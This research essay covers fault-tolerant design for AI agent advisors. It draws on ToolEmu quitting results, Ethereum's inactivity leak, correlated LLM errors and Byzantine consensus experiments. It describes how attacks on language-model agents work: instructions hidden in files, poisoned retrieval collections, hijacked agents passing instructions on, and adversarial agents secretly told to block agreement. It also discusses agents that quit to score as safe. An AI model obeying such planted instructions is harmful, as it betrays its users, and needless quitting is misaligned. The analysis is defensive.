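*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when language-model agents are allowed to stop. It ran 12 models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model imitates tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The user's instructions are harmless but leave out something important, and the imitated tools make a mistake likely.

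Each model worked under three prompts. One didn't mention quitting, and another allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences for any of its possible next actions, or if it needed more information to act safely. A language model rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17. The explicit instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The effect varied a great deal between models:

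| Model | Safety without quitting | Safety when told to quit | Helpfulness without quitting | Helpfulness when told to quit | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 understates the loss for the models that did most of the quitting. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. The open models mostly ignored the instruction, and their helpfulness rose slightly.

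In one task, the user wants to send all his bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent that merely had permission to quit noticed the ambiguity, guessed that the first address was the main one and sent the money. When given the explicit instruction, it stopped and asked which address to use, because nobody can reverse such a transfer.

These results support quitting as a default only where stopping is harmless. The safety score covers only the actions an agent carried out, so an agent that does nothing gets a perfect 3. ToolEmu's tools include an emergency dispatch system and traffic control. An agent that quit while somebody was waiting for an ambulance would at most lose points for helpfulness. Quitting also often means asking the user a question, as in the bitcoin example. If the user doesn't reply, the agent has stopped safely, but the task still can't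 proceed.

### Taking votes away from silent members

The agent could stop counting the advisor who doesn't answer instead of giving up on a proposal. It would then need approval from all three remaining advisors rather than all four. The decision would still rest on real approvals, but the agent might have removed an honest advisor who was only slow. Castro and Liskov warned of attackers who exploit this in systems that expel slow members.

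Ethereum has a gradual version of this remedy, called the inactivity leak. Each validator that votes on its blocks puts down a deposit, or stake, of up to 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and its vote counts in proportion to that stake. Validators vote once per epoch, which lasts 6 minutes and 24 seconds. A block becomes final if validators with more than two thirds of the stake cast the same vote in two consecutive epochs. When a third or more of the stake stops voting, new blocks still appear, but none become final.

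Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni (2024), in *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS*, describe what the protocol does then:

1. After four epochs in which nothing becomes final, the leak begins.
2. Each validator has an inactivity score. In every epoch, the score rises by 4 if the validator doesn't vote correctly, and otherwise falls by 1, but never below zero.
3. In every epoch, each validator loses a fraction of its stake equal to its score divided by 2²⁶.
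4. A validator whose stake has fallen to 16.75 ETH or less has to leave.
5. Once the active validators again hold two thirds of the remaining stake, blocks become final and the leak ends.

A validator that stays silent has a score of 4t after t epochs, so it loses a fraction of about t/2²⁴ of its stake in the next one. These losses add up to a remaining stake of

s(t) = 32 · e^(−t²/2²⁵).

The leak starts slowly because the total loss grows with the square of time. A silent validator loses about 0.15% of its stake in the first day and 7% in the first week, and has to leave after 4,685 epochs, or about three weeks.

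Active validators keep their stake. If they start with a share p of the total, their share after t epochs is p/(p + (1 − p)e^(−t²/2²⁵)). Setting this equal to two thirds gives the time to recover:

t = √(2²⁵ · ln(2(1 − p)/p)), or 4,685 epochs if that is sooner.

| Stake still voting | Epochs until recovery | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1,577 | 7 |
| 60% | 3,107 | 14 |
| 55% | 4,066 | 18 |
| 50% or less | 4,685 | 21 |

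So Ethereum can recover even if most of its validators disappear for good, which a protocol with a fixed quorum can't do.

### Two halves that each think the other is dead

Now suppose the missing validators are working, but a broken connection has split the network into two halves, each with 50% of the stake. Each half has its own copy of the chain, on which the other half appears inactive. Each copy drains the stake of the inactive validators and removes them after 4,685 epochs. One epoch later, each half finalizes its own blocks.

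The two final histories conflict even though every validator is honest. Pavloff and colleagues calculate that any split lasting longer than 4,686 epochs produces this conflict. If the two sides are unequal, the larger one recovers sooner, but the smaller one still takes three weeks.

Dishonest validators who can communicate with both sides make both histories final sooner by voting on each. This takes 3,107 epochs (two weeks) if they hold 20% of the stake, and about 500 epochs (just over two days) if they hold 33%. Ethereum punishes double voting by taking part of the validator's stake and expelling the validator, but only after somebody has put the evidence in a block. That can't happen until the two sides reconnect, and by then both histories are already final.

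Careful attackers can avoid this punishment. They alternate between the two sides each epoch, which breaks no rule. When enough honest stake has leaked away, they stay on each side for two epochs in a row to finalize that side's blocks. With 33% of the stake, this takes 556 epochs, or two and a half days. They could also delay this last step so that the leak raises their share of the stake above a third.

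Pavloff and colleagues consider these attacks unlikely in practice because the split would have to last so long. Still, with the leak, Ethereum's safety requires both that less than a third of the stake is dishonest and that splits end within three weeks, or within days if the dishonest share is nearly a third. Without the leak, the first condition would be enough to prevent conflicting final blocks, even if validators stayed out of contact for a year.

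### What happened when Ethereum lost its voters

Ethereum has twice stopped finalizing blocks, on consecutive days in May 2023, according to Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems*. Offchain Labs develops Prysm, one of several programs that validators run. In December 2025, a bug in Prysm brought the network close to losing finality a third time.

| Date | Lowest share of validators voting | Time without new final blocks |
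|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2023 | 40% | About 25 minutes |
| 12 May 2023 | 31% | About an hour |
| 4 December 2025 | 75% | None |

The cause in May 2023 was a flood of valid but outdated votes. Prysm had to reconstruct an old state of the chain to check such a vote, and did this so often that it ran out of computing power and stopped voting on time. Teku, another program, had the same problem, but a third, Lighthouse, discarded the old votes and kept working. Offchain Labs explain that Prysm kept them so that it could find the correct chain if the network had split. Lighthouse's method was better that day because the network hadn't split, but in a real split it would have made matters worse.

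Both halts ended without intervention. The second lasted long enough to start the inactivity leak for the first time. The leak's penalties can't have ended the halt, because they hardly changed the voting shares. Validators lost an estimated 28 ETH in total, while more than 560,000 of them held up to 32 ETH each. Blocks became final again because the missing validators came back. Offchain Labs concluded that the penalties work, and they did take effect, but the leak has not yet had to restore a network whose validators stay away.

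Safety seems to have held both times. The post-mortem reports no conflicting final blocks and attributes no punishments for double voting to either halt.

In December 2025, Prysm again caused problems by reconstructing old states, this time because of a bug in a recent version. For about four and a half hours, validators missed 18.5% of the blocks they should have produced. But participation never fell below the two thirds that finality requires, and *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) confirms that the network "never stopped finalizing".

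The incident also triggered the kind of default a fail-operational system needs. Most validators get their blocks from specialised builders, who supplied about 90% of blocks before the bug struck. When too many blocks go missing, the validators' software stops using builders and assembles simpler blocks itself. The bug didn't involve the builders, so the switch didn't solve the problem, but it did little damage. Users who normally send their trades privately to builders had to send them publicly, where other traders can exploit them. Data Always found three exploited trades among the users of one popular wallet, with an estimated total loss of $49.

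### Discounting advisors without giving up the threshold

A single agent makes only one decision, so it can't finalise two histories, but it can still lose contact with its honest advisors. Suppose seven advisors start with equal weight, two of them are faulty, and the agent acts when more than two thirds of the remaining weight approves. If the agent reduces the weight of silent advisors on Ethereum's schedule and an attacker cuts off the five honest ones, the agent removes them after three weeks. The two faulty advisors can then approve anything.

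The designer can prevent this by setting a minimum number of approvals that doesn't shrink with the group. If the agent always needs at least f + 1 approvals, here three, the two faulty advisors can't get the archive deleted, however many others have gone. The agent may get stuck again when fewer than three advisors are left, so it also needs a deadline and a default. Unlike these advisors, most Ethereum validators have a financial reason to come back, because they lose part of their deposit if they stay silent.

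The agent can replace a silent advisor to keep the group at full size, but if the old advisor was only slow, the agent may receive two answers for one place and must count only one. A replacement may also be faulty, so the limit of f faulty advisors has to hold across everyone whose vote might count, including the substitutes. The agent shouldn't choose the substitutes itself, because a faulty agent would choose advisors who approve everything.

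### Learning whom to follow

An agent that finds out afterwards who was right can stop listening to advisors who were wrong. Suppose it has n advisors who each answer "approve" or "refuse" to every proposal, and one of them is always right, though the agent doesn't know which. The agent starts with all n in a pool and follows this rule:

- If everyone in the pool gives the same answer, it follows that answer.
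- If they disagree, it abstains, finds out the right answer, and removes everyone who gave the wrong one.

The agent never makes a mistake, and it abstains at most n − 1 times, however many proposals it considers. It never removes the advisor who is always right, so a unanimous answer is also that advisor's answer and must be correct. Whenever the agent abstains, the advisors in the pool disagree, so at least one of them is wrong and leaves the pool. The pool starts with n advisors and always keeps at least one, so the agent can abstain at most n − 1 times.

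*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proves this for a learning program that chooses between n hypotheses instead of n advisors. The proof is the same because it uses only the answers, whether they come from hypotheses or advisors. In one of the paper's examples, a bar has one customer who starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second customer is there to prevent it. The owner doesn't know which customers these are, but wants to predict each night whether there will be a fight. With ten customers, there are 1,024 possible groups that could be at the bar on a given night, but only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. So the owner has to say "I don't know" on at most 89 nights.

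The rule also limits how much a dishonest advisor can obstruct the agent, because an advisor who refuses a good proposal stops it once and then leaves the pool.

### Trading mistakes for abstentions

The limit of n − 1 can be high in a large group. A hundred advisors could force 99 abstentions if only one is wrong each time they disagree. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show that the number falls sharply if the agent is allowed one mistake.

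With 100 advisors, the agent now follows the majority if the minority is smaller than √100 = 10, and otherwise abstains. Either way, it then removes everyone who was wrong. Each abstention removes at least ten advisors, whichever side was wrong, so there can be at most ten abstentions before the first mistake. If the agent follows a majority that turns out to be wrong, only the minority remains, which is fewer than ten advisors. The agent then goes back to requiring unanimity and abstains at most eight more times. The total number of abstentions is therefore below 2√n, or 20.

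In general, an agent that may make m mistakes needs at most

(m + 1) · n^(1/(m + 1))

abstentions. For 100 advisors, this gives the following figures. The first row uses the slightly better limit of n − 1, and the last describes an agent that always follows the majority and so at least halves the pool with each mistake.

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 13 |
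| 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from allowing the first mistake. Sayedi and colleagues connect this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you must try every floor from the bottom up. With two, you can skip floors until the first egg breaks, then use the second to check the floors you skipped. The best strategy takes about √(2n) drops for n floors, and a similar refinement reduces the agent's abstentions from 20 to about 14.

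Permitting mistakes helps little in small groups. With four advisors and one permitted mistake, the formula gives four abstentions, but an agent that makes no mistakes needs only three.

The number of mistakes also doesn't show how bad they are. Suppose a company still needs exactly one of its 1,000 archives, and each of 1,000 advisors names a different one. An agent that must not make mistakes may have to abstain 999 times, while an agent allowed one mistake never has to abstain. The second agent deletes every archive it considers until it deletes the one the company needed. It makes only one mistake in up to 1,000 decisions, but the company loses the only archive it needed.

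### What the learner has to be told

These limits depend on two strong assumptions, one of which is that some advisor is always right. If even the best advisor is occasionally wrong, the agent may remove it early and later make a mistake that all the remaining advisors support. The agent may also end up removing every advisor, which at least shows that the assumption was false.

The other assumption is that somebody reveals the right answer, which may take years for an archive. Even if the agent keeps the archive and nobody ever opens it, the company can't be sure that it was safe to delete. Li and colleagues' rule needs the right answer only after an abstention. Permitting mistakes requires more, because the agent has to notice when it has made one. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) points out that the models that trade mistakes for abstentions need the right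 answer whether or not the learner abstains, and it studies the harder case in which the learner gets feedback only by abstaining.

Learning from outcomes can end a stall caused by disagreement but not one caused by silence, because the proof assumes that every advisor answers. Suppose three of the four advisors approve, the fourth is silent, and the agent abstains, then learns that approval was right. No advisor gave a wrong answer, so none leaves the pool, and the same thing can happen with every later proposal. The limit of three abstentions no longer holds. The designer could treat silence as a wrong answer, but the silent advisor may be the one who is always right, and then the guarantee against mistakes is lost too.

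### Letting a mentor decide

An agent could experiment instead of relying on advice, but this is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that eventually act optimally in any computable environment. To be sure of this, such an agent has to keep trying everything, because something it has neglected might turn out to be better. For the strongest form of optimality, they prove that every possible event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. The proof assumes that the agent can't obtain almost perfect rewards forever, because an agent that could do so would be able to stop exploring.

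Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, therefore leave new actions to a mentor, who may be a person or a program that is known to be safe. Their agent has many models of how the world might work and gives each a probability, which it updates as it observes more. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share β of the total probability, such as 95%.
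2. For each plan, it works out the expected reward under the worst of these models, and it picks the plan for which this is highest.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how much reward the mentor would get.
4. If this estimate exceeds the value of its own plan by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose the next action. It also does so if its own plan has a worst-case value of zero.

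Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. Both results require the agent's models to include the true descriptions of the world and the mentor.

They also prove a safety guarantee that covers disasters the designers haven't thought of. For any event E that has never happened, such as the loss of the company's only copy of its accounts, one of the agent's models matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. This requires that E be simple enough for the agent's models to recognise. Until E happens, this model fits every observation as well as the true model does. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering it, so every plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

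If w is the probability that the agent gives the gloomy model at the start, the probability that it never causes E before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

For example, if w is 0.001, the agent needs β = 0.99999 for a guarantee of 99%. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest strengthening the guarantee by first letting the mentor act alone for a while, which gives the agent more confidence in the true model.

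The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones. If nobody has ever closed the leaking valve, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave it to the mentor to close it the first time. The agent is also an idealisation, because its calculations are feasible only with very simple models.

### A mentor who doesn't answer

The falling rate of deferral doesn't limit the total number of questions the way n − 1 limits abstentions. An agent that asked with probability 1/t at step t, for instance, would ask about 14 times in the first million steps but would never stop asking altogether. Cohen and Hutter give no deadline by which deferral becomes rare, and they know of no finite-time performance bounds for environments as general as theirs.

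In their model, the mentor also chooses an action every time the agent asks. The agent never has to wait, so the model doesn't cover a mentor who is asleep or has left the company. This matters most when every plan has a worst-case value of zero, because the agent then has no acceptable action of its own. A designer could treat the mentor's silence as an instruction to do nothing. An absent mentor would then formally be one who often chooses to do nothing. The theorem would still guarantee that the agent eventually does at least as well as that mentor, but this is very little help while the valve is leaking.

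## What counts as a faulty advisor, and what if advisors fail together?

With a threshold of k ≥ f + 1, the faulty advisors can't get an archive deleted by themselves. But the designer still has to decide what makes an advisor faulty and how many to expect. PBFT specifies every correct message, so a replica that deviates from the protocol is faulty. Advisors have no such specification, because the company asks for their judgement when nobody can write down the right answer in advance.

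### Which failures count towards f

Suppose the agent proposes to delete an archive that the company still needs, and an advisor approves. The advisor may have taken a bribe, opened the wrong folder, or, if it is a language model, obeyed an instruction hidden in one of the archive's files. An attacker can plant such an instruction without access to the advisor's account. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites tests of commercial coding agents in which such attacks succeeded 50% to 80% of the time.

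The agent receives the same valid approval in all three cases. For the threshold to protect archives that the company needs, the designer therefore has to include in f every advisor that might wrongly approve, whatever the reason. The earlier calculations counted a sincerely mistaken advisor as honest, so they guaranteed an honest approval rather than a correct one. He and Yu count sincere mistakes separately, as e, and require more than f + e approvals, which is the same threshold as including the mistakes in f.

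| What the advisor does | Can it help a bad proposal pass? | Can it hold up a good proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no answer | No | Yes |
| Lies deliberately | Yes | Yes |
| Obeys an attacker's hidden instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Sincerely misjudges the proposal | Yes | Yes |
| Correctly refuses a bad proposal | No | No |

The refusal in the last row blocks the action, but it isn't a fault, because the agent asks its advisors to hear their objections. Suppose a designer with seven advisors sets k = 5 so that the agent can still act when two are silent. If the designer also treated two refusals as faults to tolerate, k would have to drop to 3, and the agent could then delete the archive even if four advisors objected.

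An honest advisor may also refuse a good proposal. This can lead to the wrong verdict, but it doesn't make the agent wait forever if k + r ≤ n − f + 1, because the agent then reaches a verdict without a clock however the honest votes split.

Faults in computers don't require bad intentions either. Frank and colleagues classify a processor as Byzantine if it silently miscalculates, and report that such errors become more frequent as processors age.

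A hijacked server stays faulty until somebody repairs it, but a person or model that misreads one proposal in twenty is faulty only on those proposals. A designer who assumes f = 2 is therefore assuming that no proposal will mislead more than two advisors. Nobody can guarantee this, so the designer has to estimate how often more than two will be misled.

### Five advisors with one error in common

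Suppose five advisors each misjudge 5% of proposals, and the agent follows the majority. With f = 2, the guarantee fails when three or more advisors are wrong about the same proposal. If their errors are independent, this happens for about one proposal in 860, or 0.12%, which is the figure Patel and colleagues calculated for five models.

Now suppose that in 2% of cases something misleads all five at once, such as an outdated inventory that lists the archive as a duplicate. To keep each advisor's overall error rate at 5%, let each one err independently in the other 98% of cases with probability p = 0.03/0.98, or about 3.1%. The probability that three or more are wrong is then

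0.02 + 0.98 × [10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵] = 0.0203,

or about one in 49. Each advisor is as accurate as before, but the guarantee fails more than 17 times as often.

The usual remedies are to add advisors or require more approvals. Both work very well against independent errors, but neither helps against the shared one:

| What has to go wrong | Independent errors | One shared cause in 2% of cases |
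|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 advisors are wrong | 1 in 860 | 1 in 49 |
| 6 of 11 advisors are wrong | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 50 |
| All 5 advisors are wrong | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 50 |

A designer who required all five approvals would therefore give up liveness and gain almost no safety in return.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system votes on the results. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program, written separately by programmers at two universities, and ran each version on a million tests.

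The individual programs were extremely reliable, but more than one of them failed on the same test much more often than independence would predict. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". They limited this conclusion to the problem their programmers had solved. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they stressed that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

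*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a separate experiment in which twenty programs contained 61 distinct faults. Only seven of these were common to several programs, but a single fault could affect as many as 14 of them. Proper testing would have caught most of the seven easily. The two that were hard to catch both came from ambiguities in the specification, which every team had read. The agent's advisors also all read the same proposal, so an ambiguous sentence in it could mislead several of them.

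### Language models that are wrong together

A company that takes its AI advisors from different developers may still find that they make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions with four options each, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the expected figure would have been 33%. On another set of 12,032 questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of highly accurate models from different companies.

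This measure doesn't apply directly to approvals. An advisor that can only approve or refuse has just one way to be wrong about a given proposal, so two advisors that are both wrong about it always agree. The relevant measure for the agent is how often advisors are wrong about the same proposal.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly models' errors are correlated. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model was counted as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. The correlation φ between two models' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. The average φ was 0.39, which happens to match the example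 with the outdated inventory.

Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the n real ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ).

For n = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding models with the same average correlation could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

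The sentence pairs are a hard test because Kohli deliberately included many that people disagree on, so a model that disagrees with most people may still have a reasonable interpretation. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes. In another of Kohli's tests, which is closer to an approval, the models only had to say which of two responses was better. The correlation there was 0.44, and the models' majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model. Patel and colleagues' figure of 0.08 for different model families shows how much the correlation depends on the task and the models.

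Kohli estimates that people do better, with ten human labels worth between four and six independent votes, depending on the task. This supports including some people among the advisors, although the estimate treats the people who labelled the sentences as interchangeable.

In other measurements from 2026, adding models also helped little. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes on the same kinds of sentence task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

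The models' confidence may not reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 shared more wrong answers with each Claude model than chance would predict, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for one of the three. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were highly confident in the answers they got wrong together. The sample is small, and all four models were wrong on only six questions.

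If the agent relied only on the most accurate model, an attacker who hijacked that model could approve anything. Several advisors still protect the agent if a few are hijacked, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a proposal is good than agreement among the same number of independent advisors would be.

The choice of models can reduce the problem. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with less accurate models that made different errors. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and made the panel's majority slightly more accurate. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to recognise models that make different errors in advance. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, measured how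 much a compression program could shorten one model's text by reusing patterns from another's, and compared the models' errors on ten unrelated tests. The least similar pairs still shared more errors than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

If the agent and its advisors run on related models, the advisors may approve a bad proposal for the same reason the agent made it. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company.

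### One source that misleads everyone

Advisors can fail together even if they have nothing in common except what they read. Chu describes an attack on systems that look up documents before they answer. By adding as few as five false documents to a collection of more than 10,000, researchers could make such a system give the answer they wanted more than 90% of the time. If all the advisors consult the same collection, an attacker could mislead them all this way without taking control of any of them.

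Shared tools pose the same danger. Chu describes an incident involving the email service Postmark, in which AI agents sent email through a compromised server that secretly added another recipient to outgoing messages. The attacker received copies for an extended period before anyone noticed. Five advisors who had checked the text and recipients of such a message beforehand would all have approved something different from what the server sent. Signing the exact message wouldn't have prevented this, because the compromised server handled it after the approvals.

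Frank and colleagues give an example from services that spread trust over several machines so that users don't have to trust any single one. Azure Confidential Ledger and Signal's key recovery service both protect their machines with special security hardware, such as Intel's SGX. The discovery of a flaw in such hardware raises the risk for every machine that uses it.

A designer can allow for shared causes of failure by listing what each advisor depends on, including its model, documents, tools and administrator. The limit f has to be at least the largest number of advisors that depend on any one item that might fail. If three of seven advisors run on the same model, f should be at least 3, so the agent needs at least four approvals. If all seven rely on the same inventory, which may be wrong, f is 7 and even seven approvals are not enough, so the designer has to give some advisors another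 way to examine the archive.

The effective number of votes can't replace this analysis, because it summarises average correlation, whereas f has to cover the worst case. Nine advisors with an effective number of 2.18 votes may still share a weakness that misleads all nine.

### Does the theory require deterministic members?

Chu also argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to networks of language models at all. According to Chu, the theory assumes that members behave deterministically and verifiably, while language models give varying answers for reasons nobody can inspect.

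A Byzantine member may do anything, including choosing its messages at random, so the proofs already cover random behavior by faulty members. Honest members may also behave randomly, as they do when they toss coins in Ben-Or's protocol. Protocols such as PBFT count messages and rely on there being at most f faulty members; they do not verify any member's reasoning.

Determinism matters when honest members have to produce identical outputs. A PBFT client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have sent it. If the replicas were language models summarising a document, the honest ones might all write different summaries, and the client would never get f + 1 matching results. The group would lose liveness although no replica was faulty. A solution is to have one model write the summary and the others vote on that exact text. An agent's advisors already work this way, since they answer "approve"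 or "refuse" to a fixed proposal, and their answers can match even if their reasons differ.

Random answers create a problem if the agent can ask again. Suppose an advisor refuses a bad proposal nine times out of ten. If the agent asks it ten times, the chance of getting at least one approval is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The advisor may also sign both an approval and a refusal of the same proposal. This breaks the calculations about overlapping quorums, which assume that an honest member never votes both ways. To prevent this, the advisor should store its first answer before sending it, and repeat that answer whenever it receives the same proposal. The designer also needs to limit how often the agent can resubmit a slightly reworded proposal.

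For the claim that language models need something new, Chu cites a proof by Yongrae Jo and Chanik Park. They supposedly showed that tolerating Byzantine language models requires new methods of verification that no classical protocol provides. But Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, prove nothing of the kind. Their paper describes a working system in which some models write answers and others score them. The system combines the scores in a way that limits the influence of extreme ones, and chooses the answer with the best result. (Chu's bibliography lists the paper twice, with different co-authors.)

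The design relies on classical assumptions and tools. Messages arrive within a known time, agents sign them, and a broadcast protocol stops a faulty agent from sending different versions to different recipients. Byzantine agents may behave arbitrarily, while agents that hallucinate count as honest if their answers aren't too unusual. Jo and Park warn that dishonest evaluators may gain influence if the honest ones' scores vary widely. They also mention non-determinism as a challenge for future work with programs on a blockchain, which would again need honest models to give matching outputs.

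The protocols need only an upper limit, f, on the number of faulty members. Within that limit, they work regardless of how many members are faulty or which ones, and an advisor that becomes faulty halfway through counts towards f. This answers another objection from Chu, that the theory assumes a fixed and known number of Byzantine members, whereas the number of hijacked agents can grow.

The growth is dangerous, though, because a hijacked agent can include the attacker's instructions in its messages to other agents, which may then obey them and pass them on. Once more than f members have been hijacked, the guarantees no longer hold. Signatures don't prevent this, since a hijacked agent signs with its own valid key. Advisors that never read each other's messages can't hijack each other this way, but an instruction hidden in the proposal can still reach them all.

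## Do language-model agents reach agreement in experiments?

Groups of language models often fail to agree in experiments, even when a simple rule would guarantee agreement. The theorems assume that honest members follow a protocol exactly, but in most of these experiments the prompt states only the goal, and each model has to work out how to reach it. Groups do much better when ordinary code handles some of the steps, such as removing extreme proposals before the models see them.

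### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one whole number. The agents ran on one of two small open models, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer it to any other. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

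With no Byzantine agents, 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16.

The agents would have succeeded every time if they had all followed a fixed rule in which each agent announces its starting number, then adopts the lowest number it has seen and votes to stop. Every message arrived on time and no agent lied, so none of the impossibility results applies. The agents failed because they didn't settle on a common rule.

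Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. The Byzantine agents had secret instructions to prevent agreement. They could propose any number and give false reasons, but they had to send the same message to everyone. Adding just one made the success rate collapse. Nearly all the failures were timeouts, and the honest agents rarely stopped with a wrong result, so the groups mostly kept safety but lost liveness. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because each setting had only 25 runs. With that many runs, a success rate near 50% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 32% to 68%.

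Because the Byzantine agents couldn't equivocate, all honest agents saw the same list of proposals. Any fixed rule for choosing from that list would have produced agreement and avoided timeouts, but no fixed rule could guarantee the validity condition, which requires the chosen number to be one that an honest agent started with. Suppose nine honest agents start with nine different numbers and the rule picks the fourth agent's. If the fourth agent is instead Byzantine but behaves just like an honest agent with that number, the rule still picks that number, although no honest agent started with it. An occasional invalid result is therefore unavoidable in this game.

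### A warning slows the group down

Qwen3-14B also succeeded less often when the prompt warned that some agents might be malicious, even though all the agents were honest in every run. It succeeded in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it. Groups took about half as long to agree without the warning. Each prompt had roughly 150 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, the second prompt includes an assurance that there are no malicious agents, although Berdoz and colleagues describe it as not mentioning them. The experiment therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and a neutral prompt might have given a result in between.

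The warning prompt also contains a contradiction. According to one line, all agents must propose the same value to win, but according to a later one, only the honest agents must. An honest agent that follows the first line won't vote to stop while anyone disagrees, so one Byzantine agent can keep it waiting until the time limit. This weakness of unanimous rules may explain some of the timeouts. The largest group, with eight honest and four Byzantine agents, can also stall because stopping takes eight votes. If the Byzantine agents all vote to continue, a single hesitant honest agent is enough to prevent the group from stopping.

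### Dropping the highest and lowest proposals

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether a filter from classical consensus theory could help. The filter removes the f highest and f lowest proposals. If five honest agents propose 20, 22, 23, 25 and 26, and two Byzantine agents propose 48 and 49, the average of all seven is 30.4, which is higher than any honest proposal. With f = 2, the filter removes 20, 22, 48 and 49, leaving 23, 25 and 26, which average 24.7.

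The remaining numbers always lie within the range of the honest proposals. If a number above that range remained, the two numbers removed from the top would be at least as high, so all three would have to come from Byzantine agents, and there are only two. The Byzantine agents can still pull the result towards one end of the honest range. If they both propose 26, the filter again leaves 23, 25 and 26.

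Fifteen honest agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and again had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Some Byzantine agents pushed towards the top of the range and others towards the bottom. In the filtered runs, a program removed the extreme proposals before the honest agents saw them. Anand and Pappas ran each setting below ten times. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

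| Temperature | No Byzantine agents | Two, no filter | Two, with filter | Four, no filter | Four, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
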